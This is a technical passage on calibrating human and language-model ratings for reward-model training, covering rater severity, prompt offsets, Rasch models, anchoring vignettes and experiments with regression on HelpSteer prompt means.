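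Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from the older ShareGPT collection, were easier and separated the models less. Neither explanation fits all the data. The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT but drew strong judgments. HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT too, and Scale AI handled their annotation, but the distribution of judgments resembles the multilingual one. Because these judgments are comparisons, a difference between the companies would change only the size of the gaps between responses. With absolute ratings, it could also have raised or lowered every rating in 13 languages.

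The shared standard g(x) remains in the expected rating under both arrangements. A model with quality q′ = q − g(x) and no shared standard fits every rating exactly as well as a model with quality q and standard g(x), so no correction based only on the ratings can distinguish the two.

### Averaging several raters

The simplest correction is to have several people rate each response and take the mean. Its benefit depends on the single-rater reliability, ρ. Set the total variance to 1, so that the signal (real differences between responses) has variance ρ and everything else has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging n independent raters leaves the signal alone and divides the rest by n, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

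ρ_n = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated a single-rater reliability of 0.48. For three HelpSteer2 raters, the formula then gives 3 × 0.48 / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 1.44 / 1.96, or about 0.73. Five raters would give 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take ten.

The starting figure is uncertain. Comparing one annotator with the others gives 0.62 instead of 0.48, which raises the three-rater figure to 0.83. The higher figure for the raters who remain after filtering doesn't belong in the formula, because the project chose those raters for their agreement.

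The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Three annotators from the same harsh team violate this assumption, and averaging their ratings converges on the team's severity. Any tendency the raters share also counts as signal in the reliability estimate, including the allowance they all make for hard prompts. A dataset could therefore have a reliability of 0.95 and still have scores at the wrong level on every difficult prompt.

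### Standardising each rater's scores

Another common correction subtracts each rater's own average and divides by the rater's own standard deviation:

y* = (y − mean_j) / sd_j.

Standardizing each rater's scores to the same mean and standard deviation removes differences in severity and spread, and it needs no extra ratings. But it assumes that every rater received responses of the same average quality and variety. If one rater's prompts led to worse responses, standardizing also removes that real difference in quality.

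Suppose rater A rates four responses to cooking questions and rater B rates four responses to questions about tax law. Both use the scale the same way, but the model that wrote the responses is worse at tax law.

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, cooking | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rater B, tax law | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

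Selecting the four responses with the highest raw ratings, out of eight, keeps all the cooking answers, and their average quality is 3.5. After standardisation, the filter keeps two responses from each rater, and the average falls to 3.0. Two tax answers that "miss the overall goal" now have the same score as two fully helpful recipes.

But the same eight numbers have another possible explanation, and the table doesn't show which one is correct. If the tax answers were as good as the recipes and rater B was two points more severe, standardising would be exactly right and the raw filter would have discarded two excellent tax answers.

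Even when responses are assigned at random, a rater's average depends partly on which responses they happened to get. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point, severity has a standard deviation of half a point, and there is no other noise. Subtracting the rater's average removes the error from severity, which has variance 0.25, but adds an error from the average quality of the rater's batch, which has variance 1/n for a rater who saw n responses. The two variances are equal at n = 4. With fewer responses, the correction adds more error than it removes, while at 100 responses the added variance is only 0.01.

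*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes the machine learning researcher John Langford, who tried normalising reviewers' scores as programme chair of a 2012 conference and "generally found it significantly harmful". This is probably because each reviewer sees only a handful of papers, usually close to their own specialism, so the batch is neither large nor random.

### Overlapping raters and the Rasch model

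Because raters A and B never rated the same response, we cannot separate their severity from the effects of their prompts. In the simple model y = q − a_j, adding one point to the quality of everything B rated and one point to B's severity leaves every predicted rating unchanged. This is the same statistical problem as the prompt offset, with raters in place of prompts.

When two raters score the same response, its quality is the same for both, so the difference between their ratings estimates the difference in their severity. Raters A and B can also be compared indirectly if each shares responses with a third rater, C. A single shared response gives a poor estimate, though. If each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the estimated difference in severity has an error of about 1.1 points from one shared response and 0.16 points from 50. Comparing teams requires overlap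 between them as well as within them. If three Korean annotators rate every Korean response, we can compare those annotators with each other, but we can't tell whether the Korean team is harsher than the English one. Bilingual annotators could link the two teams by rating responses in both languages.

With enough overlap, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate quality and severity at the same time. It belongs to a family of models that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this version:

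log( P_k / P_(k−1) ) = θ − δ − a_j − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that the rater chooses category k, and P_(k−1) is the probability that they choose the category just below. θ is the quality of the item rated, δ is the difficulty of the question asked about it, a_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for category k. If there is only one question, such as helpfulness, δ can be omitted.

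If θ − τ_4 = 1 for a response, a rater with zero severity is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either rating. Fitting the model to all the ratings produces an estimate of θ for each response that adjusts for its raters' severity, so a 3 from a harsh rater indicates a higher θ than a 3 from a lenient one.

Unlike a plain average, the model allows thresholds to be unevenly spaced. But it assumes that every rater has the same spread and that each rater is equally severe on every prompt. A rater who is strict about code and lenient about poems violates the second assumption, and the fitted severity will be too low for code and too high for poems. In the Rasch tradition, practitioners normally treat poor fit as a reason to revise the questions, the categories or the pool of raters, rather than to add parameters to the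 model.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have the same difficulty when they compare countries. If people in one country describe their health as "good" more often than people elsewhere, they may be healthier or may mean something different by the word. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed asking every respondent to also rate some hypothetical people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. A vignette describes the same person to everyone, so, as King and colleagues point out, any variation in how respondents rate it must come from how they use the scale.

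For a reward model, the vignettes would be a small set of fixed prompts and responses that every annotator rates. Suppose there are two, one poor and one good. Annotator A gives them a 1 and a 3, and annotator B gives them a 0 and a 2. Both then give a new response a 2. For A, the new response falls between the two vignettes, and for B it matches the good one. The simplest correction replaces the original number with this position: below the poor vignette, equal to it, between the two, equal to the good one, or above it. King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that corrects the answers and is designed to reduce the survey's cost.

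Vignettes can connect teams that rate nothing else in common, so they are the natural correction when each language has its own raters. Raters must apply the same standard to the vignettes as to their normal work, and they must all understand the vignettes in the same way. A programmer who rates a recipe harshly may not rate code harshly, and translation may make a vignette better or worse. Vignettes also don't correct a standard that all raters share, because if they all make allowances for a difficult prompt, they make the same allowances when it appears in a vignette.

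Detecting a shared standard requires evidence from outside the ratings. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions checking reported voting against public records and reported health against medical tests. Some prompts allow a similar check. If programs that pass half of their tests get a 3 on hard problems and a 1 on easy ones, raters may well be making allowances for difficulty, though a program that passes half the tests on a hard problem may also be more useful.

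### When nothing is known about the raters' scales

All these corrections assume that a rater's distortion has a fairly simple form. Wang and Shah doubt this and ask what can be done if each rater's scale is an arbitrary increasing function, perhaps chosen by an adversary. Many researchers had concluded that only the order of each rater's scores is useful in that case. On that view, if each rater sees just one item, there is no order to use, and choosing the better of two items is no better than guessing at random.

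Wang and Shah prove that one can do better if items are assigned to reviewers at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer would score the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would score them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.9 and the worse one scores 0.1, so the better item leads by 0.8. If the strict reviewer gets the better item, it scores 0.3 and the worse one scores 0.7, so the better item trails by 0.4. Choosing the item with the higher score is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so it does no better than a coin flip.

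The wrong lead is smaller than the right one, however, and this holds for any increasing scales. Adding the better item's lead under the two assignments gives

[f₁(better) − f₁(worse)] + [f₂(better) − f₂(worse)],

and both brackets are positive. A rule that trusts large leads more than small ones therefore gains on average. Wang and Shah choose the higher-scoring item with probability (1 + w)/2, where w increases with the lead d, for example w = d/(1 + d). In the example this is right 72 percent of the time under the first assignment and 36 percent under the second, which averages to 54 percent. They also prove that no rule without such a random element can beat the coin for all possible scales.

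Four percentage points is a small gain, but it shows that scores from uncalibrated raters contain some information about items that no one has compared. The rule's accuracy depends heavily on random assignment. If the strict reviewer always gets the better item, as might happen when the most demanding experts handle the prompts that models answer best, the same rule is right only 36 percent of the time.

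### How people use rating scales

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same 800 machine translations of German sentences into English. Sixteen university students rated single translations from 1 to 5. Fourteen others chose between two translations of the same sentence, with the option of stating no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice to test whether each student gave consistent answers. The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

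| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different raters, each rater standardised | 0.28 | – |
| As in the row above, most consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |

Agreement between raters was about equally poor in both tasks. Standardising was a fair correction here, because every pair of raters had translations in common and the material came from one shuffled pool. It raised agreement by 0.05. Dropping the less self-consistent half of the raters added another 0.22. Raters did differ in severity and spread, but in this group inconsistency was a much bigger problem, and no adjustment of the scale can fix it. Kreutzer and colleagues chose whom to keep by self-consistency, not by agreement with others, so the improvement is less circular than if they had removed dissenters.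 Pairwise judgments can't be standardised, so the pairwise column has a gap.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later summary of this work, cites the two final figures, 0.51 and 0.39, as evidence that ratings are more reliable. That advantage appears only after filtering, which kept eight raters in one task and five in the other.

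Better agreement among the raters barely improved the reward models trained on their labels. Kreutzer and colleagues correlated the models' scores with the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a professional one, so a more negative correlation is better. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on everyone's standardised ratings and −0.23 for the one trained only on the consistent raters' ratings, presumably because averaging over 16 people had already removed most of the noise. Models trained on pairwise judgments reached −0.13, both with all raters and with only the consistent ones.

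*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection that shows how far apart untrained raters can be. In it, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models on subjects of their own choosing. They rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it, and no guidelines defined a good response. The ratings bunch at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it starts.

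Different participants sometimes happened to send the same prompt and get exactly the same response. In 40 such cases, most with only two raters, the highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 35.4 points, or about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Eight people rated the same short greeting, an offer of help in reply to "hello", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100.

In another 44 cases, one participant received identical responses from two or more models, and the ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. In nearly all of these cases the identical responses were on the screen together, so the comparison measures how precisely people can place a slider twice. Their consistency from one day to the next may be much lower. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in the same dataset in which one participant gave the same prompt,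 response and model scores 15 to 90 points apart. These must be mostly different cases, because three-quarters of the differences that Kirk and colleagues found were below 7 points. The later search looked only for differences of at least 15 points, so it shows that large inconsistencies occur but not how often.

Kirk and colleagues considered standardising each participant's ratings and described the dilemma of the two raters above. A participant who gives low scores throughout may be a pessimist, or may come from a community whose questions the models answer badly. They concluded that they could not distinguish these cases with their data. Raw and standardised scores ranked the 21 models in almost the same order.

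PRISM assigned up to four models at random to each opening prompt, so every model was rated by both harsh and lenient participants. But participants wrote their own prompts, so nearly every prompt has exactly one rater, whose severity is mixed into the prompt's average score. PRISM's ratings can therefore be useful for ranking models and still be a poor guide to whether models do better on questions about religion or about recipes.

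### Language models as raters

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate responses, could solve the problem of assignment because it can rate every response in every language. If one judge does all the rating with one prompt, and its severity is constant, that severity cancels from any comparison.

Judges differ from one another. Sachdeva and Boudol measured nine language models on a collection of social media comments that thousands of people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions about each comment. For this comparison they used 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. They held the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values fitted to the human ratings and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. As in the rest of this section, severity means a tendency to choose lower ratings, so a rater with low severity sees hatefulness readily.

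All nine models were less severe than the median person. Their severity estimates included −0.18 for GPT-5.4, −0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. At these values, GPT-OSS 120B has about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories for the same comment. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). A project that changes judges halfway through, or uses one judge for coding prompts and another for chat prompts, therefore has the same problem as one with separate rater pools.

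A judge's severity can also change with the wording of its instructions. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, and four of the nine models became significantly more severe. Their odds of choosing the higher category fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

Severity also depended on what the comment was about, which is more troubling for comparisons across prompts. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of model and targeted group on 5,990 comments, and 82 of the 126 adjustments were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. Each adjustment is a prompt offset within a single judge, so subtracting the judge's overall severity doesn't remove it. These numbers shouldn't be applied to helpfulness, which is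 a different judgment from hatefulness, but the same method would work on helpfulness ratings if enough people had rated the same responses.

Judges can agree well with each other without using the categories sensibly. On a properly working scale, each step up requires more of the quality than the step before, so the thresholds τ_k increase. For the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the models' thresholds were out of order. As a result, some middle categories were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, and an average that treats the categories as equal steps is misleading. Yet the models agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of 0.76. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.92) but spaced the most severe questions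 much further apart, so the two scales did not share a unit.

Judges also bunch their ratings away from the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models from three companies to score 597 clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5, with about 100 drawings at each level. All the models tended to give a 1 to drawings that clinicians had scored 0 and a 4 to drawings that clinicians had scored 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, did not remove the tendency, and neither did taking the medical vocabulary out of the prompt. The bunching did not show up in the usual summary figures. GPT-5 was within one point of the clinicians on 92 percent of drawings, about the same as a vision model trained on clinicians' scores, whose ratings did spread over the whole scale.

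When models rate helpfulness, their ratings bunch at the top of the scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5. The most probable rating was 5 for 55 percent of the responses with Qwen3-8B, 69 percent with Llama-3.1-70B and 77 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. The dataset's human ratings average well below the top of their scale. The models' ratings can't be used to select the best 30 percent of responses, because at least 55 percent are tied at 5.

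The expected digit, the sum of each digit times its probability, preserves more information than the most probable digit. If a judge gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, the expected digit is 4.9. If the probabilities are 0.6 for 5, 0.3 for 4 and 0.1 for 3, it is 4.5. The most probable digit is 5 in both cases. Using the expected digit breaks the ties but leaves the scores crowded together, with medians of 4.62 to 4.89 for the three judges.

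The crowding affects statistics that depend on the distances between scores. For Llama-3.1-70B, the between-prompt share is 0.32 when calculated from the expected digits and 0.46 from their ranks, although both put the responses in the same order and so would select the same ones.

For closed models that return only a digit, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski drew ten ratings per response and averaged them. Even so, the two closed judges they tested gave tied scores to 27 and 36 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Averaging ten draws from one judge evens out the randomness of sampling, but unlike ratings from ten different raters, the draws all share the same severity, the same reluctance to use part of the scale and the same allowances for hard prompts. Repeating the question can therefore make a judge's ratings almost perfectly reliable in the Spearman–Brown sense without bringing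 any prompt's scores closer to their correct level.

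## Training a reward model to predict ratings

Regression trains a reward model to match the rating people gave each response, whereas pairwise training only compares the scores of two responses. If the model scores every response to one prompt too high, the regression loss rises even when the responses are in the right order. Regression is the most direct way to determine the prompt offset from absolute ratings, but the scores can be no more comparable across prompts than the ratings are.

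### From hidden state to rating

The network is almost the same as in pairwise training, with a linear head on the internal state at the end of the response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues gave the head five outputs, one for each attribute annotators had rated, and trained it to minimise the squared difference between each output and the corresponding rating. They made two passes over the data with base models of 70 and 340 billion parameters and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out ratings.

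Longer responses tend to be better, so a model trained only on preferences may learn to reward length itself, a common error. Training the model to predict several attributes, including verbosity, is meant to prevent this by encouraging it to represent length separately from quality.

Most uses need a single number, however. Wang and colleagues computed it as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, choosing the weights that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts with one of each. Because RewardBench compares responses only within a prompt, this method ignores offsets between prompts. That is fairly safe here because annotators judge helpfulness and correctness against what the prompt asked for. A weight on complexity would be riskier, since a small penalty might help to pick the plainer of two responses to the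 same prompt but would also lower every score on a prompt about tax law relative to one about breakfast.

Wang and colleagues argue that regression makes scores comparable across prompts, so that a response scored 4 on one prompt is better than a response scored 2 on another. They did not test this claim separately, but part of it follows from the loss.

### The two parts of the squared error

Suppose a prompt has n responses with scores r_1, …, r_n and ratings u_1, …, u_n. Let e_j = r_j − u_j be the error on response j, and let ē be the average error, which equals r̄ − ū, the mean score minus the mean rating. Writing e_j as (e_j − ē) + ē and squaring produces a cross term, 2ē(e_j − ē), which sums to zero over the responses. The loss on the prompt is therefore

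(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − ū)².

Adding a constant c to all the prompt's scores raises every e_j and ē by c, which leaves the first term unchanged. The second term, the squared error of the prompt's mean, becomes (r̄ + c − ū)² and is smallest when c = ū − r̄, so only this term determines the offset.

If two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 2.5 and 1.5, the errors are −1.5 and −0.5, so the mean squared error is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. The gap between the scores is one point instead of two, which contributes 0.25, and their mean is one point too low, which contributes 1. Adding one point to both scores would reduce the mean squared error to 0.25 but would not change the Bradley–Terry loss.

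The within-prompt term also fixes the unit of the scores. With two responses it equals (score gap − rating gap)²/4, so the loss rises if the score gap is larger or smaller than the rating gap. The term is always zero for a prompt with only one response, so that prompt contributes only through the level of its rating. A model can still learn to order responses from a dataset like PRISM, where many prompts appear once.

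All this applies to prompts in the training data. A new prompt has no mean rating to match, so the network has to predict the general level of its ratings from the text.

### Expected ratings and shrinkage

Different people may rate the same response differently. If their ratings have mean m and variance v, a score s has an average squared error of v + (s − m)², which is smallest at s = m. A regression model therefore learns the expected rating given the prompt and the response.

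Squared error trains the reward model to predict the expected rating, which, as the previous section showed, combines the response's quality, the standard that raters share for the prompt, and the severity of the team that handles the prompt.

Training also distorts the scores, because the model can predict ratings better on some prompts than on others. If it explains a fraction R² of the variance in ratings, the best predictions have only R² times as much variance as the ratings. The predictions shrink towards the average rating, and they shrink most on prompts where R² is lowest.

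Suppose responses about cooking and responses about tax law both have a mean rating of 2.87, the HelpSteer2 mean, and the model explains half of the variance in ratings for cooking but a tenth for tax law. The table shows the typical score a simple linear predictor would give.

| Rating the response would get | Typical score, cooking | Typical score, tax law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

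A filter that keeps only scores above 3.2 keeps the typical excellent recipe but discards the typical excellent tax answer. If the filter instead discards only scores below 2, it removes the useless recipe but keeps the useless tax answer. The scores no longer rank answers consistently across the two subjects, even though the ratings did and the offset is correct on average for both.

Preferring the recipe makes sense if the goal is the highest average rating in the kept set, because the model has better evidence that the recipe is good. But selecting this way is systematically biased against unfamiliar subjects, which matters if equally good answers should have an equal chance of selection.

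Shrinkage toward the average rating is a property of the best predictor on the mix of prompts that people rated. If a kind of prompt is missing from the data, as code is from HelpSteer2, the loss doesn't determine the prediction for it. A network may predict a score near the average, or it may extrapolate to a confident but wrong one.

### The assumption of equal steps

Squared error treats every one-point step on the 0-to-4 scale as equal. The HelpSteer guidelines describe the levels in words and give no reason to think the steps are equal. A response moves from 1 to 2 by becoming of some real help, and from 3 to 4 by leaving no room for improvement.

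The spacing between rating levels affects the order of the scores only when ratings are uncertain. Suppose response A always gets a 2, while response B gets a 0 half the time and a 4 the other half. Both have an expected rating of 2, so a regression model gives them the same score. But if the five levels were really worth 0, 0.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, A would be worth 3 and B would be worth 2 on average. If they were worth 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 4, A would be worth 1 and B would still average 2.

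A Likert scale has a few ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue that averaging Likert ratings reflects an annotator's preferences only if the annotator perceives the steps between levels as equal, which nobody can verify. They discuss ranking text-generation systems by average rating, but a regression model averages ratings in the same way. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal and only one gave a reason. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't help, because it rescales every step by the same factor, so unequal steps stay unequal.

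Even if the steps on the rating scale are equal, rounding can reverse a comparison of average ratings. Suppose an annotator rounds every impression up to the next whole number. One system always writes texts worth 2.9, which all get a 3. Another writes texts worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, which get a 3 and a 4. The second system has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3, though its texts are worth only 2.6 on average. Such a reversal can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart.

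That condition limits the problem for systems that differ greatly, but it helps little with prompt levels. The standard deviation between prompts in HelpSteer is about half a point, so most prompts are less than a point apart.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remaining objection is to averaging ratings from people who use the same scale differently. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proved that such ratings can be combined if everyone agrees on which outcome is best, which is worst, and what number each of those two gets. In machine translation, a correct and an incorrect reference translation come close to meeting this condition. A story or an open-ended chat has too many different excellent answers for anyone to supply the best one. The HelpSteer guidelines try to meet the condition without references by defining both ends of the scale in words for every prompt.

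They also tested the standard method on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They expected readers to prefer each larger model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale confirmed two of the five expectations. When annotators instead read some stories from two systems and stated the probability that they would prefer one system to the other, their answers confirmed all five. The test is only suggestive, because the expectations are plausible guesses.

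When ratings must be averaged, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales. The slider ratings in PRISM are a reason for caution, because they bunch together and so recreate a coarse scale with steps of unknown size. An alternative is to keep the categories and change the loss.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression predicts how likely a response is to exceed each rating level, without assuming that the levels are equally far apart. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it because its labels are categories rather than measurements. For each of 186,000 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, a language model classified the user's next message as rejecting the response (1), correcting an error (2), engaging positively (3) or expressing satisfaction (4).

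For each threshold k = 1, 2, 3 the model predicts P(y > k), the probability that the label y is above k. The loss for one response is

L = −Σ_k [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k)) ],

where 1(y > k) is 1 if the label exceeds k and 0 otherwise. It adds up three yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the model predicts P(y > 1) = 0.9, P(y > 2) = 0.6 and P(y > 3) = 0.1. If the label is 3, the first two answers are yes and the last is no, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72.

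The final score is the expected label, R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3), which here is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. Weighting the four labels by their probabilities, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, gives the same result: 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.6.

This loss also fixes the offset. In the classic form of the model, P(y > k) = σ(s − τ_k), where s is a single underlying score and the thresholds τ_k are the same for every prompt. Adding a constant to s on one prompt changes all the predicted probabilities for its responses, and comparing them with the labels shows whether the change improved the fit.

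Whether it avoids equal steps depends on the design. In the classic form, R rises whenever s rises, so the order of the responses doesn't depend on the spacing between labels. If the network predicts each probability separately, adding them up brings back equal steps, because every threshold contributes one point. A response that is equally likely to get a 1 or a 4 then scores 2.5, the same as one equally likely to get a 2 or a 3.

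Peng and colleagues tested comparability on 948 held-out exchanges in which the user reacted positively or negatively. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction outscores one with a negative reaction when the two can come from different conversations. WildReward did clearly better than the models trained on preference pairs. But the same pipeline produced the training and test labels, which favours WildReward. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used WildReward to select HelpSteer responses, the average human rating of the selected responses was within the range obtained with six other reward models.

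### A distribution over nine ratings

An expected rating of 2 can mean that everyone would give a 2 or that raters would split between 0 and 4. Wang and colleagues needed the probability of each rating for one of their training methods, so they assumed a bell-like distribution whose width depends only on the predicted score. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the model outputs the distribution itself. It has no linear head, and instead reads the prompt and response and assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are the distribution over ratings, and the score is again a weighted average of the ratings.

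The main training data are ordinary preference pairs. The model treats the two ratings as independent random draws, and the probability that the chosen response wins is

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_s p_c(s) · P(rejected response's rating < s),

where p_c(s) is the probability that the chosen response gets rating s. Training makes this probability large.

Training on comparisons alone does not make a fixed scale from 1 to 9 an absolute rating. If the model puts all its probability on 9 for the chosen response and 8 for the rejected one, the chosen response wins with probability 1. The same happens with 2 and 1, so the loss is zero in both cases even though the ratings differ by seven points.

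Additional labels remove most of this freedom. They mark each response as bad, normal or good, corresponding to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the loss then rewards only probability in the right region. If both responses are good, for example, it rewards probability on the pair 9 and 8 but not on 2 and 1. In a naive version of this loss, when the responses belong to different regions, all positions inside those regions are equally good, so training stops pushing the scores apart. The published method, Region Flooding Tuning, widens the permitted regions to restore that pressure. It can train on a mix of labelled pairs and pairs that have only a preference.

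The 32-billion-parameter model trained without quality labels scored most of 100 expert-chosen good responses above 5 and most of 100 bad ones below 5. The preferences alone can't explain this, so the level of the scores probably came from the language model's prior knowledge of what a high or low rating means. When trained with the labels, the model scored the good responses from 7 to 9 and the bad ones from 1 to 3, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 10.6 to 5.2 percent.

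Separating excellent responses from terrible ones is an easy test of a common scale, and most selection decisions involve responses much closer in quality. Within a region, the method still relies on comparisons, so an 8 on one prompt may be no better than a 7 on another. A language model produced the quality labels for general prompts, with light manual correction. Accuracy improved on some benchmarks and fell on others.

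### Training with the right, wrong and missing means

The decomposition of the squared error suggests an experiment, since one can change the term for the prompt's mean and leave the within-prompt term alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models under three conditions:

- Correct means: the loss is the ordinary squared error, (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − ū)².
- Permuted means: ū is replaced by the mean rating of another prompt, chosen at random.
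- Omitted means: the loss contains only the within-prompt term.

A random prompt's mean carries no information about the current prompt, so the model predicts it best by giving the same number every time. Permuting the means therefore pushes the model to give all prompts the same average score, while omitting the term doesn't constrain the averages.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. They trained each model five times per condition, with matched initial values and data order. Each trained model then scored 4,492 responses to 1,123 new prompts. The outcome measure was the average human helpfulness rating of the 30 percent of responses that the model scored highest.

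| | Mean rating of top 30%, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Mean rating of top 30%, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Permuted means | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Omitted means | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, using the correct means raised the average by 0.118 points compared with omitting them (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160) and by 0.111 points compared with permuting them (0.062 to 0.157). At 0.6 billion parameters, the gains were 0.095 and 0.122 points, respectively. All four gains were positive in each of the five matched runs. The intervals are adjusted for the two comparisons at each size.

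A tenth of a point on the scale from 0 to 4 matters because there is less than one point of room for improvement. Random selection gives 2.850, and sorting by the human ratings themselves gives 3.808, which no scorer could match because the ratings contain noise. The larger model covers 39 percent of that distance with omitted means and 52 percent with correct ones.

The omitted-means model had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who chose among the three by a standard benchmark would have picked it and filtered data less well. Fitting the means lowered within-prompt accuracy by only about one percentage point.

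The experiment shows that a model can learn the general level of ratings from text and apply it to new prompts. It can't show that this level is a fair measure of quality, because the same annotators, following the same guidelines, produced both the training and test ratings. If they all rate responses to hard prompts more leniently, a model that has learned this leniency selects better as measured by the test ratings.

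### The same experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs in which annotators had a clear preference, and tested them on 378 HelpSteer prompts. The training and test ratings come from different projects, with different annotators and procedures. This experiment includes Bradley–Terry baselines, one of which uses the difference in ratings as a margin, so that a large difference requires a large gap in scores. Another baseline is a regression model trained to predict 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other.

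| Training (1.7B) | Mean rating of top 30% | Within-prompt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| Omitted means | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Permuted means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
| Bradley–Terry with rating margin | 3.072 | 0.668 |
| Regression on 1 and 0 | 3.054 | 0.629 |
| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |

When the task involved choosing among responses to different prompts, using correct means beat Bradley–Terry training by 0.180 points (0.124 to 0.244), although the two differ little in within-prompt accuracy. When the task was only to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was an uncertain 0.016 points.

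Two-thirds of the 0.180-point advantage must come from something other than the means, because the omitted-means model, which like Bradley–Terry has no information about them, still beats Bradley–Terry by 0.120. One possible source is that squared error uses the size of the rating gaps, but Bradley–Terry training with a margin also uses it and gained only 0.030. The training settings could also contribute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned regression and Bradley–Terry separately for within-prompt accuracy, and at 0.6 billion parameters the chosen settings differed in learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The three conditions with different means shared one configuration, so comparing them is cleaner, although that configuration was tuned for correct means.

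The weights of the original 1.7B models with permuted and omitted means were lost after scoring. Retrained versions ranked in the same order, with correct means first.

### Why means without prompt-level variance helped

A reward model can still learn from HelpSteer2's prompt means, even though the dataset's between-prompt share is about zero. The share describes whether one response's rating helps to predict the rating of the other response to the same prompt. Even if it doesn't, a pair can have a high or low average because both responses happen to be good or bad.

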